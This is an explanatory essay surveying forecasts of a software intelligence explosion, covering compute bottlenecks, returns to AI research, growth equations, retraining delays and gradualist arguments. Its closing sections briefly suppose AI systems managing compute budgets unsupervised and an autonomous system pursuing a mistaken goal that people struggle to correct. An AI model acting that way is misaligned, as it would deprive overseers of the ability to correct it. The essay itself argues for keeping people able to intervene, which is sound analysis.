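Davidson also infers ρ from the maximum speed. Talks with AI researchers led Davidson to think a maximum below 10 implausible, and one below 30 fairly implausible. With unlimited thinking, a laboratory could optimise every part of its software, stop failing runs early and come up with much better ideas, while a washing-machine factory has few such options. Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. This estimate expresses an informed intuition about the maximum speed in the formula's terms, so it adds little for anyone who does not share that intuition. Davidson notes that a sceptic could accept that the maximum speed is low.

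Davidson considers his most important reply to be that progress might need only one route that requires few experiments. In the CES formula, whichever input is scarce limits progress. But there may be several ways to improve AI, and researchers can choose whichever suits a world with abundant labour and scarce chips. They might learn enough from very small models, use one model's output to train the next, or write better "scaffolding", the software around a finished model that lets it use tools and work in steps. If any of these could produce a lot of progress by itself, the limits on the others would not matter. Whether one could is an open question. Testing scaffolding and generating training data both take a lot of inference compute, which comes from the same stock of chips.

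### Did a shortage of researchers ever cap progress?

The two inputs play the same role in the formula, so if scarce compute can cap progress, scarce labour can too. A commenter on the forum version of Davidson's note, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, used this symmetry to check the theory against history. Compute for AI experiments had grown about a hundred-million-fold in the 13 years since AlexNet, the image-recognition program that began the current boom, while research labour at the frontier had grown perhaps a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold.

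A low elasticity fits these numbers badly. If labour and compute were in balance when AlexNet appeared, chips should now be so plentiful relative to researchers that more chips would hardly help. If the two are in balance today, chips must have been so scarce in AlexNet's time that extra researchers would have achieved almost nothing. Neither seems true. Another participant objected that compute had become vastly cheaper relative to labour, so companies would have bought much more of it per researcher. That explains the growing ratio of compute to researchers, but when σ is below 1, an input that gets cheaper should take a falling share of spending. The first commenter thought it obvious that compute's share of AI companies' budgets had not fallen.

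Davidson found the objection "pretty compelling" against the simple formula and became more confident that ρ is above −0.2. The objection is weaker if the scarce input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has changed much less than compute has.

The same commenter imagined an AI company with OpenAI's resources but a staff of aliens. The aliens think ten times more slowly than people, and the best of them is only about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. This company would probably progress much more slowly than OpenAI, perhaps ten times more slowly. If so, it would be a strange coincidence if better researchers stopped speeding up progress at exactly the level of OpenAI's current staff. Sceptics could reply that the aliens would have more chips than they could use, while human researchers visibly want more. Davidson thought this reply possible but rather implausible,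 since even the aliens could use spare chips to test many designs automatically.

An asymmetric version of the sceptical view withstands these objections better. In this version, more compute would always help, but better labour would multiply the benefit only up to some limit, perhaps because researchers would by then be designing experiments as well as anyone could. The commenter found this somewhat plausible, although it oddly implies that if labour and compute kept growing together, more labour would eventually be worth nothing.

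### Methods that need large training runs

Apart from limiting experiments, scarce compute could cap progress because some new methods may help only in very large training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a comparison between the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design, the LSTM. In a training run of 10^15 operations, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM to reach the same result. At 3 × 10^16 operations, it needed 26 times less. If that trend continued to 10^23 operations, the advantage would exceed 20,000-fold, but the experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude below that scale.

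Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals the training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and the quality of the available algorithms, A. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 2 to 10 raises capability from 20 to 100, but raising A further to 1,000 leaves capability at 100. Beyond that point, AI researchers' discoveries would not improve capability until the company could afford a larger training run. Learning more from small experiments would not help either, because the missing input is training compute.

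They also suggest a way around this limit. AI companies may have found methods that work well at large scale because they were scaling up and had good reason to look for them. AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Many such methods might exist, but it is hard to know before anyone has looked seriously.

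### The odds of an explosion despite the bottleneck

Models of an intelligence explosion often leave out the compute needed for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts only the inference compute that runs the AI researchers, though it acknowledges that a shortage of experiment compute could hold back progress. Davidson's earlier report on the subject assumed ρ = 0, which Davidson now considers probably a little too high.

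Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40% after accounting for the compute bottleneck, though he calls this estimate very tentative. An explosion here means that effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so an explosion would fit around five years of progress into one. Erdil and Barnett call an explosion unlikely by default but say they cannot rule it out. Their view overlaps with Davidson's, and he was not sure how much he disagreed with them.

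Davidson argues that if ρ is between −0.2 and 0, compute would make little difference until labour had grown about 100,000-fold. The table suggests that compute would matter sooner, since at 1,000 times today's labour the speed-up is 10-fold if ρ is −0.2 and 32-fold if ρ is 0.

Whether a ceiling rules out an explosion of that size also depends on how fast software improves today. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, a 100,000-fold gain within a year would require progress to average about 10.5 times today's speed. The manufacturing ceiling of about 6 is too low for that, but the ceiling of 32 at ρ = −0.2 is high enough. Anson Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI essay is that software efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold, the required speed falls to 5 times today's, just under the manufacturing ceiling. Even then,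 AI researchers would have to get close to the ceiling almost at once and stay there all year while new ideas became harder to find.

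## The view that better software alone can cause an intelligence explosion

Better software would let a fixed stock of chips support a larger AI research workforce, but the remaining ideas would get harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that the workforce could well grow faster than the difficulty. If so, AI that could do all software research would set off a software intelligence explosion.

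### The loop, step by step

The argument begins when AI can do every task involved in improving AI software.

1. The chips that trained this AI can run a very large number of copies of it, so the supply of research labour jumps.
2. The copies find improvements faster than people did. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months, and guess that automation might cut this to one or two months.
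3. The improvements go into the AI researchers themselves, so the same chips can run more of them, or faster and more capable ones.
4. The larger workforce looks for further improvements, which are harder to find because the easy ones are gone.
5. If the workforce has grown more than the difficulty has, the next doubling takes less time than the last. If it has grown less, progress slows.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the last step with a toy model. One AI researcher fills all the available chips and writes one paper a month. Its first two papers make AI twice as efficient to run, so after two months the chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing.

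Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Ideas are still getting harder to find, but two researchers can write three papers in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The total time, 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … months, never exceeds eight months, so efficiency in the model becomes infinite by then. Progress speeds up whenever a doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the previous one.

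### How large are the returns to software research?

Eth and Davidson express this condition as a number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research done on it doubles. They count any improvement as a doubling if it is worth as much as running twice as many copies. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If researchers never duplicate each other's work, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, which is 1.35 times as long at r = 0.7 and 0.63 times as long at r = 3.

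Progress could be fast even if r is below 1. If AI can already do all the research, the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would become about 30 times better in under a year.

Researchers can estimate r from human research, before AI takes over the work. For algorithms of all kinds, Eth and Davidson divide a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by the growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7% a year. This gives an r of about 4, though they put little trust in it. They have better data for image recognition, where Epoch AI compared how fast training became more efficient with how fast the number of researchers grew. Its central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Similar studies gave 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (learning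 by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logical constraints. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a later Epoch AI estimate of 1.89 for language models, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21.

Because these studies miss some kinds of progress, Eth and Davidson raise their estimate to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because the past gains came while researchers' computing power was growing rapidly. A later paper from Forethought, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, makes the adjustments one at a time:

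| Adjustment | Resulting r |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable AI, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run, such as better scaffolding | 4 |
| No growth in compute for experiments | 3 |
| No new, larger scales of hardware with easy discoveries of their own | 1.7 |
| Returns decline as software improves before full automation | 1.2 |

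The final figure is close to the measured one only because large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel out. Omitting either of the two upward adjustments would put the result below 1. The first doubles r, based on small machine-learning experiments that suggest a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6 and put the chance that progress speeds up after automation at about 60%.

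The adjustment for hardware scale may be the most important. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson accepts that some algorithms help more in larger training runs, so algorithmic progress might be only half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve r and could "very plausibly" block an explosion. The 2025 estimate already includes a similar cut, from 3 to 1.7, so halving the final 1.2 would count much of the effect twice. Replacing that earlier cut with a full halving, and keeping the same method for the last step, gives an r of about 1.05, almost exactly at the threshold.

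### The growth equation

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, presents the loop as an equation adapted from a standard model of economic growth:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

- **A** is the efficiency of AI software, or how much research labour each unit of compute supplies. **dA/dt** is how fast A is rising at a given moment.
- **δ** (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
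- **C** is the compute that runs the AI researchers, which stays fixed in a software intelligence explosion.
- **λ** (lambda), at most 1, allows for duplicated work. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up research by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5.
- **β** (beta), above 0, measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves.

In the growth model, dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β), where L is research labour. When AI does all the research, labour is compute multiplied by efficiency, so L = CA. Substituting CA for L gives the equation above. The extra factor A^λ represents the feedback loop, in which better software supplies more researchers.

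Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, δC^λ A^(λ−β). When efficiency doubles, this rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If λ − β = 0.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and the total time for infinitely many doublings converges to 6/(1 − 0.87), or about 46 months. If λ − β is instead −0.2, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, so progress slows.

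| Total gain in efficiency | Latest doubling, λ − β = 0.2 | Time so far | Latest doubling, λ − β = −0.2 | Time so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 4 times | 5.2 months | 11 months | 6.9 months | 13 months |
| 32 times | 3.4 months | 23 months | 10.4 months | 40 months |
| 1,024 times | 1.7 months | 35 months | 21 months | 10 years |
| About 1 million times | 0.4 months | 43 months | 7 years | 50 years |

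The two cases are hard to tell apart in the first year. Ord warns that the outcome is extremely sensitive to small differences near the threshold, while measurements of AI progress are rough and noisy. An estimate of r that ranges from 0.4 to 3.6 therefore leaves the long-run outcome open, even though its central value is above 1.

The 46-month total also depends on the length of the first doubling, and for λ − β = 0.2 it is about 7.7 times that length. If automation cut the first doubling to one month, as Eth and Davidson think possible, the whole series would take under eight months.

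### How much progress could fit into a year?

Davidson and Houlden use a similar equation to forecast the size of an explosion, with compute held fixed after full automation. They put the chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20%. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, from software and compute combined. AI advanced from GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page, to the model behind the first ChatGPT in three such years.

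Most of the speed in Davidson and Houlden's central case comes from the initial jump in research labour. They define full automation as replacing each researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times faster, which multiplies research labour by 900. In their formula, this makes software progress about 15 times faster. Surveys of AI researchers implied speed-ups of 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easiest improvements.

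Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of AI progress, so three years of overall progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before. An initial eightfold jump in the pace of software progress is enough if it lasts most of the year, even with no further acceleration. They set the elasticity of substitution at 1, which removes the manufacturing ceiling of 5.7 times that would otherwise rule out such a jump.

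The feedback loop adds little speed at their central values. They set λ at 0.6 and β at 0.25, and count labour as half of the research input, so the effective λ is 0.3, only 0.05 above β. Each doubling therefore takes 0.97 times as long as the last. Compressing ten years into one would require a bigger initial jump or higher returns that last for much longer.

The explosion ends in their model because r falls as software approaches the best that any software could do. Each doubling of software efficiency lowers r by the same amount, until r reaches zero at that limit. Progress starts to slow once r drops below 1. If r starts at 1.2, this happens a sixth of the way to the limit on a logarithmic scale, which is roughly a 70-fold gain in training efficiency for their midpoint limit.

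One of the least certain numbers in the forecast is how far software can improve before it reaches its limit. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning, while a future model might need 10^29 operations of training to become as capable. Matching human efficiency would therefore be a 100,000-fold improvement. Software could probably learn more efficiently than people do, because people spend little of their lives on focused study, live too short a time to make full use of their brains' capacity to learn, and have brains that evolution had to build from slow biological parts. Davidson and colleagues guess that such limitations leave room for another 4 to 12 factors of ten, which puts the midpoint for the total at about 13 factors of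 ten.

Davidson and Houlden use a lower range of 6 to 16 factors of ten. No measured gain in algorithmic efficiency comes close to that. Even the 700-fold gain for GPT-2 that Cunningham and colleagues report is less than three factors of ten. How r falls is also a guess. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that returns might decline while software is still far from the limit, perhaps because further gains need enormous experiments, or might stay high until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

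### Cheaper AI labour and smarter AI

In the growth equation, A measures efficiency, so as it rises the same chips provide more research labour of the same quality. Ord points out that this is not an intelligence explosion and calls it an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion". He thinks it may give a lower bound on progress, since AI researchers could also choose to make AI smarter whenever that helped more.

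Extra labour might be worth less than the equation implies. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If research depended only on the total amount of labour, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. Davidson and Houlden's forecast includes gains in capability but converts them into an equivalent number of copies, so it also assumes that more copies can substitute for greater capability.

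Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of that work each unit of compute produces. In the model, an explosion requires both to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, AI needs almost no compute for its own tasks, but the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress. Improving capability alone spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

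Tasks that only humans can do limit how much AI can increase research output. If AI can do a share s of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour can multiply output by at most (1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ)), where σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. At Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61, the maximum multiplier is about 6 if AI can do half the tasks and about 370 if it can do 90%. These figures assume that people move to the tasks AI can't do and that a shortage of experiments never limits research.

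Tadepalli estimates a separate r for each condition. For efficiency, he divides the growth rate of efficiency on fixed tasks (0.92 a year, on a logarithmic scale) by that of research staff at leading companies (0.86), which gives 1.07. For capability, he gets 3.45. When he draws the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both estimates are above 1 in 49% of cases, although he stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. The efficiency estimate is the lower of the two in 80% of cases, and uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves matters more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

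The efficiency estimate is so close to the threshold that one choice of method can decide which side it falls on. If research input includes experiment compute as well as staff, it has grown at about 1.15 a year, and r falls to 0.8. Tadepalli uses 1.15 as the high end of his range for input growth, not his central value, because his model leaves out experiment compute.

The capability estimate relies on METR's measurement of the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. To convert the length into a share of research work, Tadepalli estimates how much of that work consists of long tasks. He bases this on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, none longer than 18.5 hours, while a research project can take months. On this estimate, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that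 AI could not yet do, which may be too optimistic for research.

The model may also underestimate what smarter AI could do. If AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, Tadepalli's method would count this only as greater efficiency on that task. But an AI with exceptional research taste might find a method that no number of weaker researchers would have thought of. The growth equation assumes that more labour can replace such a researcher, and neither model explains how AI would become that good.

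### The time it takes to train a new model

A software improvement speeds up AI research only once the AI systems doing the research incorporate it. The largest gains often require a new model, and training one takes about three months. In the worked example with λ − β = 0.2, every doubling from the seventh onwards takes less than three months, so new training methods would arrive faster than models could be trained with them.

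Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, replies that training could get faster too. When efficiency doubles, a company can train a better model in the same time, or an equally good one in half the time. Davidson roughly estimates that efficiency would have to double five times for the pace of software research to double. The company would then need a sixth doubling to halve training time, so that the whole cycle is twice as fast.

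The pace of progress also doubles every five software doublings in the worked case, where λ − β = 0.2. If it doubles every six instead, each software doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last. Progress still speeds up, but the total time rises by about 20%, from 46 months to 55. In Davidson and Houlden's forecast, including retraining changed the chances of three or ten years' progress occurring in one year by no more than two percentage points.

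This reply assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. If automation came suddenly, while training still took 100 days, the delay would be much longer. In Davidson's simple simulation of that case, an explosion took about 16 months with retraining and 5 months without it. Davidson concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs have already become much shorter or other improvements account for most of the progress. Eth and Davidson note that better scaffolding, prompting and short additional training can improve a model without retraining it from scratch.

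Davidson makes a similar argument about training data. AI that invents new methods will have no human writing about them to learn from, and data better than anything people can produce will be harder to create. Davidson thinks this might make every step take 50% longer, but each step would still be shorter than the one before. This conclusion holds only if the delay stays proportional to the length of the step. If good data became steadily harder to produce, this would have the same effect as a higher β and could stop the acceleration.

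Ord reaches a more restrictive conclusion about training time. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in steps. Each step takes what Ord calls a "generation time", which is the time needed to find improvements, build them in and put the new system to work. If generation times are fixed, only a finite number of steps fit into a finite period, so efficiency cannot become infinite by any date, however large each step is. Efficiency can become infinite in a finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough. For example, if each generation time were half the previous one, infinitely many steps would fit into twice the length of the first.

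A minimum time between AI generations would matter long before progress became infinitely fast. At the recent pace, three years of progress is a 1,000-fold gain in effective compute. To fit that into one year with three-month generations, each of the four generations would have to be 5.6 times better than the last. To fit ten years of progress into one, each would have to be more than 300 times better. With one-month generations, the required gains would fall to 1.8 times for three years of progress and 6.8 times for ten.

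Ord doubts that generation times can approach zero. Some loops, such as AI rewriting its own scaffolding, take seconds, but they change only a small part of the system and would probably soon run out of improvements. Ord thinks progress could plausibly speed up while AI shortens each generation, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once generations can get no shorter, and finally level off near some limit. If the steady rate were ten times the pace of human research, AI would make a decade of progress every year.

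## The view that people and AI will advance research together

Both the compute sceptics and the people who model explosions mostly ask what would happen once AI did all the research. A third group expects people to keep an important part of the work for years, so that research speeds up without an explosion. Some of this group are making a prediction, while others are recommending that AI companies keep people involved even if they could manage without them.

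Writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" in different ways, which confuses this debate. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) lists writers who use it for any feedback from AI's abilities to AI's improvement. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for growth with no people involved. AI already helps to build AI, so recursive self-improvement has begun under the loosest definition. People who hold the gradual view doubt only that AI progress will soon meet the stricter definitions.

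### Amdahl's law

A simple argument for the gradual view comes from computer design. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part used to take. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI can do 80 days of the work instantly. People still need 20 days for the rest, so the project goes at most five times faster. To make it 12 times faster, the human part has to fit into about 8.3 days (100/12), so AI must take over about 92% of the work.

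| Share of the work AI speeds up | Overall gain if that share goes 10 times faster | If it goes 100 times faster | If it is instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 92% | 5.8 | 11 | 12.5 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The limit is severe where AI helps with only a small part of the job. In an example from *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time in a research project. Doing both 100 times faster would shorten the project by less than 5%.

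Amdahl's law assumes that more AI work of one kind can't make up for less human work of another. But a laboratory short of good judgement might, for example, run ten roughly chosen experiments instead of one well-chosen experiment, if it had enough chips. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, Amdahl's law is the special case in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is zero. At his central value of 0.61, automating 80% of tasks would allow a gain of up to about 62 times, compared with 5 under Amdahl's law. The fivefold limit is therefore a cautious estimate of the gain from automating 80% of tasks.

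The size of the human share is also uncertain. *AI’s most important number has never been measured* points out that the published estimates all come from studies of how people spend their time now. None measures the minimum the work requires. A researcher who spends a fifth of the week choosing experiments might need only a tenth with better tools.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models how much human effort is needed as AI takes on larger tasks. Each task consists of many small decisions, and some fraction of them are novel, meaning that nothing the AI has learned covers them. People therefore have to specify, check and correct the work, and the effort this takes grows in proportion to the task's size. It stops growing only if the need for human judgement disappears, and the model has no intermediate case in which effort grows more slowly than the task. If the model is right, giving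 AI bigger research projects would not free people from supervising them.

### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes a newsletter about language models, applies this kind of reasoning to the leading laboratories. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he predicts that AI will become central to building AI, but that friction will stop each improvement from producing a larger one. He expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight, though it could still be fast. He sees AI mainly as a way to keep up the pace while the cost of each further step grows exponentially.

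One source of friction is that AI does best at research with a single, narrow measure of success. The researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a tool that lets AI agents run their own experiments to lower a model's test loss (its error on text it has not seen). But a model with a lower loss is not always more useful, and a commercial model has to improve on many measures without getting worse on others. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the challenge in post-training, the work done after the long first stage of training, lies in the last 1–3% of performance. He also recalls that AutoML, a field that used algorithms to search for better model designs, caused excitement during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, but never changed his job. This precedent is rather weak, since language models can write and debug research code, which AutoML could not do, and Lambert agrees that they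 will do more.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, disputes the claim about narrow measures. He argues that AI research has many measures that are both easy to check and closely tied to general ability, such as the loss on unseen text, the time an AI takes to master an unfamiliar video game, and the number of open mathematical problems it can solve. Discoveries made on one measure also tend to help elsewhere. For example, researchers invented the Transformer for translation, but it also worked for general text and images. Patel makes a good case that useful measures exist, but he says less about balancing many of them at once, which is the skill Lambert thinks distinguishes the best researchers.

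Lambert also worries that large numbers of agents are hard to use well. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents working on different parts of a problem. Some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but very few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. Agents that run on similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. According to *Does AI speed up research?* (2026), agents in March 2026 could find improvements to leading algorithms that would take a professional about a week, but running an agent twice did not produce two weeks' worth of improvements.

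The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, where he argues that extra agents solve many problems faster but do much less to bring harder problems within reach. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, is evidence against this view, because many observers credit it to a large swarm of agents. But mathematics may suit swarms unusually well, because agents can check a proof by reasoning alone, while testing an idea about AI often takes an experiment.

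The last friction is that people allocate the chips. Company leaders raise money, choose which projects to back and decide how much compute each receives. Lambert notes that AI's early successes have been local improvements using less than $1 million of resources a day, and he doubts that companies would let AI manage billions of dollars of compute unsupervised. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* also argues that this part of research will be hard to automate. A researcher with a promising idea may spend months refining it, winning over colleagues and persuading managers to pay for a test, and these negotiations are messier than coding. Lambert considers this friction small but permanent, though it is the one a company could most easily remove, by giving an AI system a budget.

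The same essay describes how people and AI might divide the work at a hypothetical laboratory with 1,000 technical staff, where 800 look for efficiency gains within current methods and 200 look for new kinds of method. AI gives the 800 far more capacity to search. If gains rose in proportion to the number of researchers, ten times as many researchers would raise the annual efficiency gain from 400% to 4,000%. According to the essay, this is unlikely because people may already have been finding most of the practical improvements, in which case the gain might rise only to 800%, or even 480%. AI rarely has great research ideas of its own, but it could help the 200 by testing a person's idea in a great many variations.

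### How far the human share could shrink

By September, Lambert expected the cycle of designing and testing experiments to become ten times faster in the near future. Lambert did not expect the same speedup in forming hypotheses and building intuition, because people would understand results only slightly faster than before (*Where I stand on RSI*, 2026). If designing and testing experiments made up 80% of a researcher's work, the work overall would become 3.6 times faster, by Amdahl's law.

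For researchers to become ten times more productive, AI would have to take over at least 90% of the work. In Lambert's post, three AI researchers predict when this might happen. John Schulman expected it in about two years, which Beren Millidge found plausible. Charlie O'Neill expected it to take five to ten years, because someone still has to absorb the results and decide which experiment to run next.

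Amdahl's law gives the maximum speedup for a given human share of the work, and that share can change. If it started at 20% and halved every year, the maximum would rise from 5 times to 10, then 20, then 40. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. After that, research would no longer need people for their ability, although companies might still keep them for other reasons.

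The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks a human bottleneck would remain even if AI could do every task. In his view, AI can take over anything that people understand well enough to specify, but essential work that is hard to put into words remains between the tasks. His main precedent is software engineering. Many teams now have AI write nearly all of their code, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. This suggests that writing code was a smaller part of the job than many people assumed. It is weaker evidence that the remaining work will always need people, because future AI systems may learn to do it too.

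### Naam's case for a weak feedback loop

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that AI research would probably not lead to runaway progress soon, even if it were fully autonomous. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress extremely fast compared with almost any other technology.

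Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, begins with the gap between benchmarks and real research. OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their benchmark scores had suggested. Naam compares estimates of the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete with 80% success. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal data showed for the same models, and 41 times longer than Google's. His central estimate for OpenAI works out at about 12 minutes. Anthropic has not published comparable data, so the comparison leaves out a company that may be ahead.

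Naam also argues that enormous growth in AI activity has produced little extra research. By his figures, token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. At that rate, each doubling of tokens came with about 7% more experiments. A shortage of chips could explain this at least as well as a weakness in the agents. The agents may also have helped researchers choose better experiments, which would not show up in a count of experiments.

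Naam also expects each step to take more resources than the last, partly because ideas get harder to find. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* gives the example of a model whose reliability rises from 90% to 99% with ten times the compute, and needs another tenfold increase to reach 99.9%. Naam notes Anthropic's report that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the current pace. If so, some of AI's contribution to research only offsets the growing difficulty. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) describes similar findings by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who show that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more than the last.

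Naam's claim in September that there was no sign of acceleration now looks wrong. In November, METR found that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed over a year, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Naam objects that Anthropic had the most compelling evidence removed from the published report. That makes the finding harder for outsiders to check, but it is no reason to think it wrong. Still, a doubling doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself.

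Naam's estimate corresponds to a loop strength between 0.1 and 0.2, where a loop just sustains itself at 1. Davidson and Houlden's r, which has the same threshold, ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, so even their lowest value is at least twice Naam's estimate. The estimates may differ partly because Naam calibrated his with data from today's laboratories, where people still do much of the research, while Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate the returns once AI does all of it. Naam calls his calibration tentative and says he may be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

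### Gradual progress can still be fast

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Such growth would not be slow in the everyday sense, since an economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, roughly six times as fast as the world economy grows now.

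AI Impacts notes that Bostrom had used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for one lasting months or years, and "fast" for one lasting minutes to days. Much of what Christiano meant by slow would therefore be moderate in Bostrom's terms. AI Impacts also looked for times when world output had doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found only two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, so a fast takeoff by Christiano's test would break with almost all of economic history.

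Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought weaker versions of a technology are usually easier to build. Someone would therefore probably build very useful AI before anyone built overwhelmingly powerful AI, and the earlier systems would already transform the economy. On this view, a slow takeoff brings large effects sooner than a fast one, because the effects don't depend on the most powerful systems.

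*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* gives another example of progress that is both gradual and fast. In an earlier forecast, Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and to become far better than people within another year. That would leave governments very little time to respond.

World economic output can be a poor guide to the pace of research, because businesses may take years to adopt what laboratories have built. A laboratory could be doing research five times as fast, with people still involved in every step, before economic statistics changed much.

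### Co-improvement as a goal

Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that companies should try to keep people in AI research. They want laboratories to build AI that does research with people instead of AI that improves itself alone. They call this "co-improvement" because people would also gain knowledge and ability from it.

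The proposal covers the whole research cycle. People and AI would work together to choose problems, create benchmarks, think of methods, design and run experiments, and work out why a model failed. They would also develop safety methods and the values that AI systems should follow. Weston and Foerster point out that AI became good at coding after companies put a lot of effort into it. They want similar effort for research collaboration, starting with benchmarks that measure it and training data that improves it. The aim would be better research rather than more automatically written papers.

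Weston and Foerster argue that having people and AI do research together would bring faster progress than pursuing autonomous AI, because people and AI are currently good at different things. Past advances took years of human work and many dead ends. The breakthrough in image recognition, for instance, needed both a large new collection of labelled images and a new model. Weston and Foerster expect people working with AI to find the next such advances sooner. They offer no experiment that compares the two approaches, and their claim depends on people contributing something that AI can't. They also expect AI eventually to surpass people by a wide margin in every measurable task, and waiting for people would then probably slow research down.

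Their safety argument could hold even after the speed argument no longer does. An autonomous system might pursue a mistaken idea of what it means to improve AI, and people who take part in each step have more chances to notice and correct it. Co-improvement might still end in a superintelligent system that can improve itself, but people would have guided its development. This requires people to understand the research well enough to object, which gets harder as AI does more of it. Narayanan also thinks the human bottleneck is good for safety. He does not think people need to oversee every task, as long as the whole process has enough points where they can intervene.

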